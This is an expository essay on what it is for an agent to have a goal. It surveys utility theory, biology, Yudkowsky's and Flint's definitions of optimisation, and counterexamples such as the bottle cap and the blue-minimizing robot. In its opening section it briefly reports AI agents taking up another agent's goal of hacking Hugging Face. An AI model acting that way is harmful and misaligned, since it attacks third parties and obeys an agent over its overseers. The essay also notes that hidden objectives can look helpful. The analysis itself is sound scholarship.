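# What it is for an agent to have a goal: optimisation-based accounts and their objections

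## The question, and the cases an account of goals has to sort

A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an agent itself aims at. Philosophers of action, biologists and AI researchers all use the notion, but they disagree about what aiming is. One family of accounts explains it through optimisation, which is, roughly, any process that makes outcomes ranked high in some ordering happen more often than they otherwise would. These accounts mainly claim that a system has goal G when it uses a model of the world to steer events towards G.

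If something brings about the same result across a wide range of environments, it seems that it must observe its surroundings, work out how they behave, and choose its actions accordingly. From this, Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, draws the working hypothesis that an agent contains a world model, a planning component that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to select among those results. *Agent*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, adds a boundary between the agent and its environment, and channels that let information in and actions out. All this is still a hypothesis, and Altair would be as excited by a proof that something can steer robustly without such structure as by a proof that it can't.

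What it is for an agent to have a goal is still an open question. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has any. People find it hard to describe AI agents without attributing goals to them, despite an old habit of assuming that software has none and that the goal belongs wholly to the human operator. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, had supplied it. Neither example settles what makes it true that an agent has a goal.

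### Outcomes, preferences, policies and models

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, use the example of a traveller who needs a flight and a hotel room for the same day. The traveller could end up with both, the flight alone, the room alone, or neither. Each of these is an outcome, meaning anything the agent has preferences over. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. This traveller would most like to have both, then neither, then a room with no flight to reach it, and last a flight with nowhere to sleep on arrival.

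The ranking settles any choice between outcomes that are certain, but not every choice that involves risk. Suppose a cheap travel site always delivers the flight but sometimes fails to deliver the room. Whether to use it or stay at home depends on how much better the full trip is than staying at home. A ranking doesn't include that information, but a utility function does, because it gives each outcome a number. Here the traveller assigns 100 to both, 20 to neither, 10 to the room alone and 0 to the flight alone. If the site delivers the room with probability p, using it has an expected utility of 100 × p + 0 × (1 − p). Staying at home has a utility of 20, so the traveller should book when p is above 0.2.

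Poole and Mackworth define utilities, such as the 20, through a gamble. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Multiplying every utility by 100 makes no real difference, so the scale can also run from 0 to 100. Utility is not the same as money, since most people would rather have a million dollars than toss a coin for two million or nothing, although the average payout is the same.

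Such numbers exist for every agent whose preferences meet six conditions. One is transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with those preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. But real people violate the conditions. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of subjects chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. If having a goal required a full and consistent utility function, many people would have no goals.

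So it seems safer to let goals take simpler forms too. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook's earlier edition, treats the goal of getting Sam coffee as the proposition "Sam has coffee", which the agent wants to be true at the end. A doctor's preferences are more complex because the doctor has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and cost. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, would replace utility functions with "goal-models", which resemble world models but represent how the agent wants the world to be.

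A policy is the rule that takes an agent's observations to its actions. A world model is the agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which lets it predict what would follow from an action. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns, such as "sharp left at the gas station", with one who has learned a street map. Both follow a policy, since both respond to what they see, but only the driver with the map can plot a route between two points she has never driven between. To do so, she also needs to know where a left turn would take her. The newer edition of *Agent Design Space* accordingly defines a model of the world's dynamics as a model of how the world changes as a result of actions, including doing nothing.

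The notion of a world model becomes unclear beyond such examples. Ngo, whose goal-models depend on it, admits that he does not know what one is. The optimisation-based answer also depends on this notion, so it faces the same difficulty.

### An agent's own goal and its design objective

Things often do well at something without aiming at it. Richard Ngo distinguishes an agent's goals, which the agent itself wants to achieve, from its design objectives, which are what its makers built it to do well at or evolution selected it for doing well at. Insects maintain complex societies because evolution gave them suitable instincts, without needing to understand what the society is for. Similarly, a program could trade stocks brilliantly and gain considerable power for its owners without understanding how its trades affect anyone.

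The makers' goals are also distinct from any goals the system has. IBM's engineers built the chess computer Deep Blue to win at chess, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *The Road to Wanting*, the engineers wanted scientific fame, promotion inside IBM and an advance in knowledge. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and steered the chessboard, but it would be a mistake to think that it wanted the engineers to become famous. The difference between maker and system is greater with a thermostat. An engineer predicted that switching on the heater at 70°F would keep the house warm, but the thermostat contains no such prediction. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heater.

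An agent's success at the objective it was designed for is weak evidence about its own goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this point to AI safety, arguing that a system with quite different internal objectives may still look competent and helpful because good behaviour serves those objectives too.

### Three ways of ascribing goals in biology

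Biologists have dealt with these ambiguities for longer than AI researchers have. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, and "goal" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

One debate, in the mid-twentieth century, was about apparent goal-directedness in nature. A salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, a bacterium moves towards oxygen, a tadpole turns into a frog, and the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90%. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel both considered such processes goal-directed, whether or not a mind was behind them. They treated evolution itself differently, and biologists adopted the word "teleonomy" to distinguish the purposiveness of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan.

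Okasha suspects that this class of processes has little unity. Someone could know how a tadpole turns into a frog and learn nothing from it about how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from a young age to see purpose where there is none. Okasha thinks the class might be unified by an inner representation of the goal state that helps to produce the process.

Researchers on animal cognition use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. They therefore exclude an insect flying towards a light, which Mayr would include. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which experimenters train a rat to press a lever for a reward, then use conditioning to make the reward unattractive. A rat that still presses the lever is acting from habit, because goal-directed pressing depends on whether the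 animal still wants the reward. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn that the reward now depends on a different action. Okasha finds this too strict, because it demands causal reasoning as well as something like belief and desire.

It is also easy to credit an agent with too much. Portia spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments revealed no planning, although the spiders appear to scan the terrain and plan the route. They follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which gives them a direction at each moment.

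In evolutionary biology, talk of goals is often a way of talking about fitness. A biologist might say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of fellow workers because they "want" the queen's offspring to grow up instead. On Okasha's view the bee does not really want anything. Hormones drive the behaviour, and "want" refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function. He still defends the idiom, because an organism's traits mostly do serve the single end of survival and reproduction, and treating the organism as an agent captures that. The idiom misleads when the traits do not serve a single end. A parasite called the liver fluke makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself there, where a sheep may eat it. This does the ant no good, but the fluke needs it to complete its life cycle.

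In Ngo's terms, fitness is a design objective of the bee, not the bee's own goal. A design objective and a goal can differ even for a single behaviour. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, and experiments with artificial lamps suggest that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant. But the behaviour probably evolved because of an advantage that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. An optimisation-based account has to find the system's own goal. This makes its question closest to the one about animal cognition, though its answer is meant to cover machines as well.

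### The test cases

Definitions in this area often fail on particular examples, and people have begun to collect these examples. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, has a checklist that includes bottle caps, thermostats, plants, evolution and humans. The table gives eight cases with the usual verdict on each.

| Case | What tends to happen | Does it have a goal of its own? |
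|---|---|---|
| A stone | It lies still or rolls downhill | No |
| A bottle cap | The water stays in the bottle | No |
| A thermostat | The room stays within a range of temperatures | Disputed; at most in a very thin sense |
| A growing tree | It reaches full size, even after losing branches | Usually no, though some biologists call growth goal-directed |
| Natural selection | Organisms come to suit their surroundings | No |
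| A chess program | It wins games | Usually yes: to win, and nothing beyond the board |
| A mouse seeking cheese | It finds the cheese | Yes |
| A person who wants to quit smoking and keeps smoking | The smoking goes on | Yes: to quit |

Abram Demski came up with the bottle cap example in a conversation with Filan, who published it in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* and regards the cap as a rigid object designed by an optimiser, not as an optimiser itself. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) agrees and treats a rock on a beach the same way. He counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, a term he applies to a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain place. Opinions differ more on the thermostat. *The Road to Wanting* treats it as one of the simplest mechanisms with "wantlike" behaviour, but stresses that it neither predicts consequences nor searches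 through possible actions. *Agent Design Space* places it at the bottom of a range of agents with companies at the top. It has two internal states, off and heating, and only needs to distinguish between a cold, a comfortable and a hot room.

### What an account should deliver

An account of goals should sort these cases, but the usual verdicts on them can be revised. Okasha objects that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, and tested their theories against that assumption. A good account might well overturn the usual view of the thermostat or the tree, where intuitions are weak. If an account implied that the stone has a goal or that the mouse has none, the account would more likely be wrong than our intuitions.

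An account of goals should also help to explain and predict behaviour. Someone who knows that the mouse is after the cheese can expect it to try another route when a wall blocks its usual path, but a record of its past movements would not be enough to support that prediction. Accounts differ on whether this usefulness is all there is to having a goal, as it is on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that ascribing goals indicates how well a formal model fits a system and measures nothing objective. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) argues instead that mechanisms can store information about a goal, and proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish such stored information from the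 mere appearance of a goal.

Allowing for failure is probably the hardest demand for an account of goals to meet. Nagel and others tried to define goal-directedness by how a system behaves, in particular by whether it reaches the same endpoint from different starting points and despite disturbances. Okasha argues that no version of this view has managed to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, pick out one definite goal for each process, and allow for goals that the system never reaches. For example, a salmon swimming toward a stream that has dried up still has the goal of reaching it, even though it cannot succeed.

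Unlike the salmon, which at least swims towards its goal, the smoker acts against hers. She wants to quit and could leave the cigarettes in the shop, but she buys another packet. Anyone who inferred her goal from the results of her behaviour would conclude that it was to smoke.

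## Optimisation as steering: two definitions and their counterexamples

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purpose by outward behaviour. They ignored an object's inner structure and considered only how its surroundings affect it and how it changes them. They called its behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands do not move towards any final condition.

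The torpedo stays on course through negative feedback. Its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, so if it drifts to the left of a ship, it turns right. A machine can still miss if each correction overshoots by more than the last. The three authors saw the same pattern in patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. He regards the paper as central to the founding of cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems and flourished into the 1960s.

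Feedback helped make purpose respectable because it doesn't require the future to affect the present. The torpedo responds to an error that exists now. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that an object can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct it at some point. This fits a torpedo better than a salmon whose stream has dried up, since a stream that no longer exists sends no signals. Later writers on AI dropped the feedback requirement but still described systems from the outside.

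### Measuring how small a target a process hits

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) looked only at results. He started from the rarity of good outcomes. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost every other way of arranging them gives something that isn't a car. Most of the arrangements that are cars are still worse for a human user than the Corolla, for instance because the parts of the air conditioner are in the wrong places. A process that reliably produces Corollas is hitting a tiny target in a huge space, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure the power of the process by how tiny the target is.

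To do this, one ranks all the possible outcomes by the preference ordering of the process, counts those that are at least as good as the one that happened, and divides by the total. The score is minus the logarithm of that share, to base 2:

bits of optimisation = −log2 (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes with equal weight. No other outcome is as good as the best one, so reaching it means hitting a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Sixteen outcomes are at least as good as the 16th best, so the target is 16 in 1,024, or 1 in 64, which is 6 bits. The worst outcome scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits is roughly one in a million.

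A single score doesn't show much. Something that picks blindly among the 1,024 outcomes will score 6 bits or more once in every 64 tries, and its average score will be about 1.4 bits. A high score is also hard to interpret without knowing what an optimiser would have done. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's fuller statement from October 2008, presents highly optimised events as strong evidence for optimisation processes. One reader replied that if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser is present.

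The score depends on the choice of ordering. Reversing the ranking makes the outcome that scored 6 bits the 1,009th best, with a score of about 0.02 bits. We can also always choose an ordering that puts whatever happened at the top. A stone that comes to rest at one of 1,024 places on a hillside would score the full 10 bits under an ordering that ranks that place first.

Yudkowsky answers that an ordering counts only if it makes events easier to describe. Suppose a coin lands thirty times in some random-looking sequence. Explaining this by saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence saves nothing, because stating what the mind wanted requires writing out all thirty results. If a coin always lands heads, we can simply say so, without adding that the coin wants to. He also excludes processes that have no consistent ordering. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which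 displaces a third, which displaces the first, and a population going through this cycle is not optimising anything.

I think this answer deals with the stone, but it makes whether something counts as an optimiser depend partly on what the observer can predict. *Measuring Optimization Power* accepts this: a powerful enough mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine, and would not need to describe people as optimisers. It would be strange if people stopped having goals when such a mind appeared.

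The choice of baseline matters just as much. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely when nobody is steering, which is rarely true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The score is minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least this well. If the best 16 of the 1,024 outcomes have a combined default probability of one half, reaching the 16th best earns 1 bit instead of 6. When an action has several possible results, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability. An action with an even chance of the best outcome and the 16th best would score 8 bits on the original count.

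Readers objected that finding the right default is most of the problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so the default probabilities should differ. But assigning them correctly requires already knowing which outcomes are hard to reach, which is much of what the measure was supposed to determine. The score also leaves out effort. If one button brings about the best possible world and another next to it delivers a taco, pressing the first scores vastly higher, even though both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky replies to such complaints that intelligence is optimisation power relative to the resources used, so the raw score was never a measure of intelligence.

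All these scores use only the rank of an outcome. The second-best of three outcomes should arguably score higher when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a score that uses utilities to reflect this. This is difficult because utilities, like the traveller's, have no fixed scale, so multiplying them all by 100 or adding 7 to each shouldn't change the score.

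One candidate measures every utility upwards from the worst outcome, and takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this share. But the share depends on which outcome is worst, so adding a disaster with zero probability to the list can change the scores. The candidate also fails the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing and the other two supply all of the expected utility, so the second-best outcome scores zero bits however good it is.

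Another candidate comes from John Wentworth, who converts a utility function into a probability distribution by giving an outcome with utility u a weight proportional to 2^u. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a code designed for that distribution. The difference in bits between two actions equals their difference in expected utility, so it depends on the scale used for utility. If the traveller gets the full trip instead of staying at home, the gain is 80 bits on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.8 bits on the scale from 0 to 1. The post ends without a measure that meets its requirements.

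### Systems that return to their course

Someone who wins a million-to-one lottery with a single ticket achieves an outcome that measures about 20 bits, by luck alone. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* excludes such flukes because it requires that a system would still reach the outcome if it were disturbed along the way.

Flint considers a closed system that includes both whatever does the steering and whatever it steers. He calls it an optimising system if it tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction to one of a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. He imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day and still finish the house. By contrast, if somebody moves one of the balls rolling around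 a billiard table, the balls will probably all come to rest in different places. Similarly, a satellite pushed out of its orbit doesn't tend to return to it.

His most precise example is a program of a few lines that calculates the square root of two. It searches for the x that minimises (x² − 2)², starting from an estimate of 1. In each round it calculates the slope of this function at the current estimate, which is 4x(x² − 2), multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate. The slope at 1 is −4, so the first round raises the estimate to 1.004. Later rounds raise it to about 1.41421, where the slope is almost zero.

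Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next round lowers the estimate to 2.916, and later rounds keep lowering it until it reaches the same answer as before. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable mid-run.

Not every first guess works, although Flint writes that it can be any number. At zero the slope is also zero, so the program stops immediately and reports 0. A first guess of −1 leads to the negative root. If the first guess is above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, because Flint stresses that every basin has an edge and that a system pushed over it no longer moves towards its old target.

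Optimisation comes in degrees on this view. A ball rolling into a valley will recover from a push, but a barrier can stop it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can then recover from the barrier too. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, since changing a single bit of the robot's code might disable the robot. Flint adds that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, are easy to divide into a part that steers and a part that is steered, while others, such as a tree, are not. Some systems are also easy to retarget. Changing a few cells of the robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change to a ball and a valley will make the ball roll to a different place.

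As Flint acknowledges, a target set that draws in the states around it is an attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems theory. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that this makes the words "despite perturbations" redundant, because a system that is pushed but stays inside the basin must still tend towards the target. Flint adds the proposal that people have attractors in mind when they talk about optimisation, and the counterexamples are mostly aimed at that proposal.

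### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan introduced the bottle cap as a problem for any definition on which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system. Yudkowsky's measure faces this problem if the baseline is an uncapped bottle. Suppose that, without the cap, each of 100 water molecules would independently have an even chance of ending up inside the bottle. The default probability that all of them are inside is then 1 in 2^100, so the cap scores 100 bits of optimisation even though it only stays in place.

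The reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is the same as for the coin that always lands heads. It is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something that wants to keep water in. Filan grants this but is uncomfortable with it, because he thinks a program that optimises rather badly, in ways that anyone with its source code could easily predict, should still count as an optimiser.

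Flint's more direct reply is that the capped bottle's basin of attraction is no larger than its target set, since the water both starts and ends inside. If someone puts a molecule outside the bottle, the cap does nothing to bring it back. One reader objected that Flint had chosen this basin arbitrarily, and imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually hit this cap and get trapped. The example doesn't affect Flint's verdict on ordinary caps, which would not gather water even if he chose a wider basin. But his definition does seem to count the bottle with the one-way cap as an optimising system, even though that cap has no more of a goal than an ordinary one.

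Filan's other example, his liver, is harder to dismiss with a simpler description, because livers are complicated. If his liver stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would suffer. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it is wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down certain substances, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

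Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. A person trying to make money and the economy around them together form an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks that looking for the part that is "really" optimising is like looking for the part of a solar system that does the orbiting. Filan answered that he had never doubted that the liver is some kind of optimiser, since it keeps various bodily conditions stable. He had asked whether it optimises his income, and he says it doesn't.

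Flint's reply concedes too much for the definition to serve as an account of goals, because a goal belongs to someone. The person wants to be richer, not their liver or the combined system of the person and the world economy. If the definition applies only to whole systems, and there is in general no answer to which part is doing the optimising, then we cannot use it to tell whose goal the money is. Dividing a system into a part that steers and a part that is steered helps with a robot and a vase, but Flint treats that division as a feature of some optimising systems, not as part of what makes them optimise.

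### Heat, gravity and the choice of states

Other counterexamples come from ordinary physics. If one end of a metal bar is hot and the other cold, heat spreads until the temperature is the same throughout. This happens from almost any starting distribution of heat that doesn't vaporise the bar, even if somebody reheats one end halfway through. Cutting off a small piece doesn't prevent it either, so the bar is in one respect more robust than an AI system, which might stop working if a small piece of its computer were removed.

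Flint's discussion of the universe as a whole suggests a reply. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but he argues that this makes it at most an extremely weak optimising system, because almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. One can argue similarly that the great majority of ways of distributing energy over the bar's atoms give it a practically even temperature. But this reply works only if one counts arrangements of atoms. If one counts temperature profiles instead, the bar is an excellent optimiser, because for any given amount of heat there is just one even profile and an endless variety of uneven ones. The reader who proposed the bar thought that temperature profiles were usually the better choice, because they are the kind of thing people care about.

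If one adds a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy, the galaxy may tend towards a state in which the black hole is even larger. Flint agreed that this would be an optimising system, as would a large planet that draws smaller ones into itself. He compared both to a ball rolling downhill, said that a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and concluded that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, a page on the research group Dovetail's wiki, similarly accepts that attractors are optimisers, though boring ones, and uses the notion of an agent to pick out the interesting cases.

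The metal bar raised the problem of how to group states, and the problem gets worse if one is free to invent new ones. If one adds dummy variables that all return to zero after every step, the basin grows while the target set stays the same size. Ten dummy variables with two possible values each make the basin 1,024 times as large, and with enough of them any optimising system can be made to look as powerful as one likes. A program that only sets a variable to zero shows the same effect without any added variables. If the variable is 8 bits long, the program reaches one state out of 256. If it is 64 bits long, the program reaches one out of about 18 quintillion, though nobody would say that it had achieved more. Yudkowsky's measure has the same weakness, since the program would score 8 bits in the first case and 64 in the second.

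The natural remedy is to require the simplest adequate description of the states. That would remove the dummy variables but not the long variable, which is an actual part of the computer. The reader who raised the objection also doubted that two observers with different ideas of simplicity would reach the same result, or even results within a fixed amount of each other. So we should probably treat such scores as relative to a description of the system. This matters less for someone comparing two chess programs, who can use the same description for both, than for someone using the score to decide whether a system has a goal.

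### A solver with no path and a goal with no end

Flint's definition also seems to leave out some things that optimise. One program could find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by starting with a guess and improving it step by step, as in the square root example. Another could work out that the slope is 2(x − 3), solve 2(x − 3) = 0, and print 3. The second program finds the same answer, but it never has an estimate that moves towards a target, and if somebody overwrites one of its variables during the calculation, it will probably print something wrong.

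One defence treats the computer's whole initial state as the starting point, so that running the program still traces a path between states. This gives the system a path, but it doesn't provide a basin that contains the target and draws in the states around it, or make the program recover from interference. Yudkowsky's measure handles the case easily, because the score depends on the quality of the answer and not on how the program reached it. Anyone who thinks a planner could find the best plan in one step and still have the goal that the plan serves has a reason not to require gradual convergence for having a goal.

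Some goals have no final state for a system to converge on. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their speed. Wanting money can be like this too, since a bank balance has no upper limit, as Flint notes in discussing the liver. The obvious fix is to replace the target set with an ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page from Dovetail, defines optimisation this way, as the state of a system moving up an ordering over time. It adds that an ordering alone is not enough to say which of two systems is optimising more strongly, and that this typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

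Flint worried that the repair would make every system an optimising system, since some ordering always fits what a system does. The reader who had proposed the example replied with the case of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, so the only ordering that fits ranks all states equally. Flint agreed that this should count as zero optimisation, and became more sympathetic to using an ordering. But he still wanted a way to measure how tightly a system's behaviour is constrained, and he was wary of relying on how compactly one can state the ordering. That criterion is close to Yudkowsky's test of whether an ordering makes events easier to describe, so each definition, once repaired, faces the other's difficulties.

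### What steering captures

Both definitions capture something that a list of past events leaves out. *Optimization* gives the example of a chess game against Deep Blue, where it is much easier to predict that the computer will win than to predict its moves or the final position. Flint's definition helps explain why. Many different paths lead to the same kind of ending, and interference changes the path more than the ending. The same is true of the mouse that finds another way to the cheese.

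But the pattern is far too common to define having a goal, since the rolling ball, the metal bar, the black hole and the growing tree all show it. *Order-theoretic optimization* says that an optimising system may contain nobody for whom one state is better than another. Flint's reviewer objected that a spreading infection and a warming climate would also count as optimising, and argued that agents differ because they can learn, and so can steer in many environments they did not know in advance. Steering is also defined as tending to reach some state, so it doesn't obviously cover the salmon that can't reach its stream or the smoker who keeps buying cigarettes.

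Flint's most promising idea for narrowing the class is retargeting. If someone flips a sign in the code of the robot in the valley, the robot will carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, and will get round obstacles just as well. This suggests that something inside the robot specifies where the ball should go, separately from the machinery that gets it there, whereas nothing inside the ball does that. Still, retargeting isn't enough by itself. Turning the dial of a thermostat gives it a new target temperature, and replacing the 2 in the square root program with a 3 makes it find the square root of three. Filan thinks a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that one could tell from a program's code whether it optimises without running it.

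## What a model of the world adds, and whether steering already requires one

Filan suggests looking inside a system, but this helps only if one knows what to look for. On the optimisation-based account, one looks for a world model and a ranking of the outcomes that the model predicts. *Agent* describes an agent as something that does things for reasons, and on the optimisation-based account, an agent's reason for an action is what it expects the action to lead to. The rolling ball and the metal bar expect nothing, so on this account they have no goals. But requiring a world model excludes some good steerers only if they can steer well without one, and several theorems appear to show that none can.

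### Choosing by prediction

Suppose a mouse stands at a fork in a maze with cheese at the far end. According to its model, the left corridor is shorter but has only a 0.3 chance of being open, while the right corridor is long and always open. Reaching the cheese is worth 100 to the mouse by the short route and 80 by the long one. Finding the left corridor blocked and turning back is worth 60. Going left therefore has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, less than the 80 for going right, so the mouse goes right. If it then meets a wall where it expected an opening, it corrects its model and chooses again from where it is.

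An agent that works this way lists its actions, predicts their outcomes, ranks the outcomes, acts, and updates its model. The predictions and the ranking can change separately. If the mouse feels a draught from the left corridor, its estimate of the probability that the corridor is open rises to 0.6. Going left is then worth 84, and the mouse changes its plan without wanting anything different. If it has just eaten its fill, its ranking changes and it may stay where it is, although its map of the maze is the same. The account requires something in the mouse that predicts outcomes and something that ranks them, but they don't have to work by multiplying utilities, which real mice presumably don't do.

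### The blue-minimizing robot and its twin

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander imagined a machine that seems to have a goal but skips most of these steps. It rolls forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at any area whose blue value is above a threshold. An onlooker would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot shoots the hologram every time, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits its camera with a colour-inverting lens, the robot doesn't resist or compensate, and starts shooting at yellow things.

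Alexander concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and isn't minimising anything. One could add "except for holograms" to its supposed goal, but he regards this as overfitting. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence wouldn't change his conclusion, because the robot would understand how the projector works and still watch itself shoot the hologram. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the robot's makers.

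These failures alone don't show that the robot lacks a goal, because a robot with a model of the world could fail in the same way. In the comments, Wei Dai described a twin that behaves like the original but predicts outcomes and ranks them. The twin models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It would also keep shooting at the hologram, because its model can't represent holograms. It is hard to say what its goal is about, because the world is not a grid of cells. But on the model-based account, the twin has a goal and the original robot doesn't.

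Another commenter said the robots differ in what controls their decisions. The twin shoots because of what it predicts will follow, while the original's decisions don't depend on any prediction. Altering their programs shows the difference. If a programmer changes the twin's prediction so that it expects a blue cell to stay blue when shot, the twin no longer has any reason to fire. The original has no prediction to change, so the programmer could only rewrite the rule that connects seeing blue with firing.

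A defender of the cybernetic view of purpose could still say that the original robot's goal is to keep the number of blue objects at zero. The hologram would then be a disturbance too strong for the robot, as a blizzard can be too strong for a heater. This reply is consistent, but it equates a system's goal with whatever its behaviour tends to bring about in normal conditions, so it faces the same counterexamples as the definitions that rely on steering alone.

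### A table with the same behaviour

One could go further and record in a table what the twin does in response to every grid it might see. A third robot could then look up each action in the table and behave just like the twin, without predicting or ranking anything. If having a goal requires a model, this robot has no goal, although nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

Alfred Harwood argues that a lookup table can match a program's behaviour only over a limited range of inputs. A grid of ten cells by ten, each of them blue or not, has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a complete table would need a row for each. Any smaller table leaves out some grids, and a robot using it can't produce the program's answer when it meets one of them. The difference in structure therefore leads to a difference in behaviour on some inputs. If a table did cover every possible input,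 Harwood would see little to distinguish it from a program that calculates the answers.

The argument from size rules out tables but not simple rules. "Shoot whatever is blue" covers all 2^100 grids in one line and predicts nothing. Many programs also mix calculation with lookup. In Harwood's example, a program squares the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a table of ten rows. He counts this as actually computing the function, because the calculation captures something important about it. A compact system that succeeds in a huge range of situations has probably captured some structure in its task, but it may have done so with a good rule instead of a model.

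### Selection and control

Having a model also differs from searching through options, though the two are easy to confuse. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process tries out candidates. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, constructs a possible solution, gets a score for it, tries another, and outputs a single choice at the end. The solutions it tries along the way matter only as information. A control process gets one attempt, as when a heat-seeking missile follows a single path and every turn affects where it can go next.

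The distinction explains part of the trouble with Yudkowsky's measure. A selection process has an explicit list or space of candidates, so we can compare its output with a random candidate. The missile's alternatives are paths it never took, which raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

Neither kind of process needs a world model. In natural selection, candidates are tested in the world, where organisms survive or die. A plant controls its growth in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. Conversely, a system can have a model without searching. Demski suggests that a guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from a formula, though he is not sure how actual missiles work.

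Demski quotes a definition from an earlier essay on optimisers inside AI systems. It says that an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This excludes the bottle cap, but it also excludes a missile that calculates its course directly, even if the missile represents its objective and predicts where the target will be. It also excludes the program that solved an equation for the lowest point of a curve instead of approaching it step by step. Excluding the missile is a problem if goals depend on predictions guiding action, because then it shouldn't matter whether the agent compared a thousand plans or worked out the best one directly.

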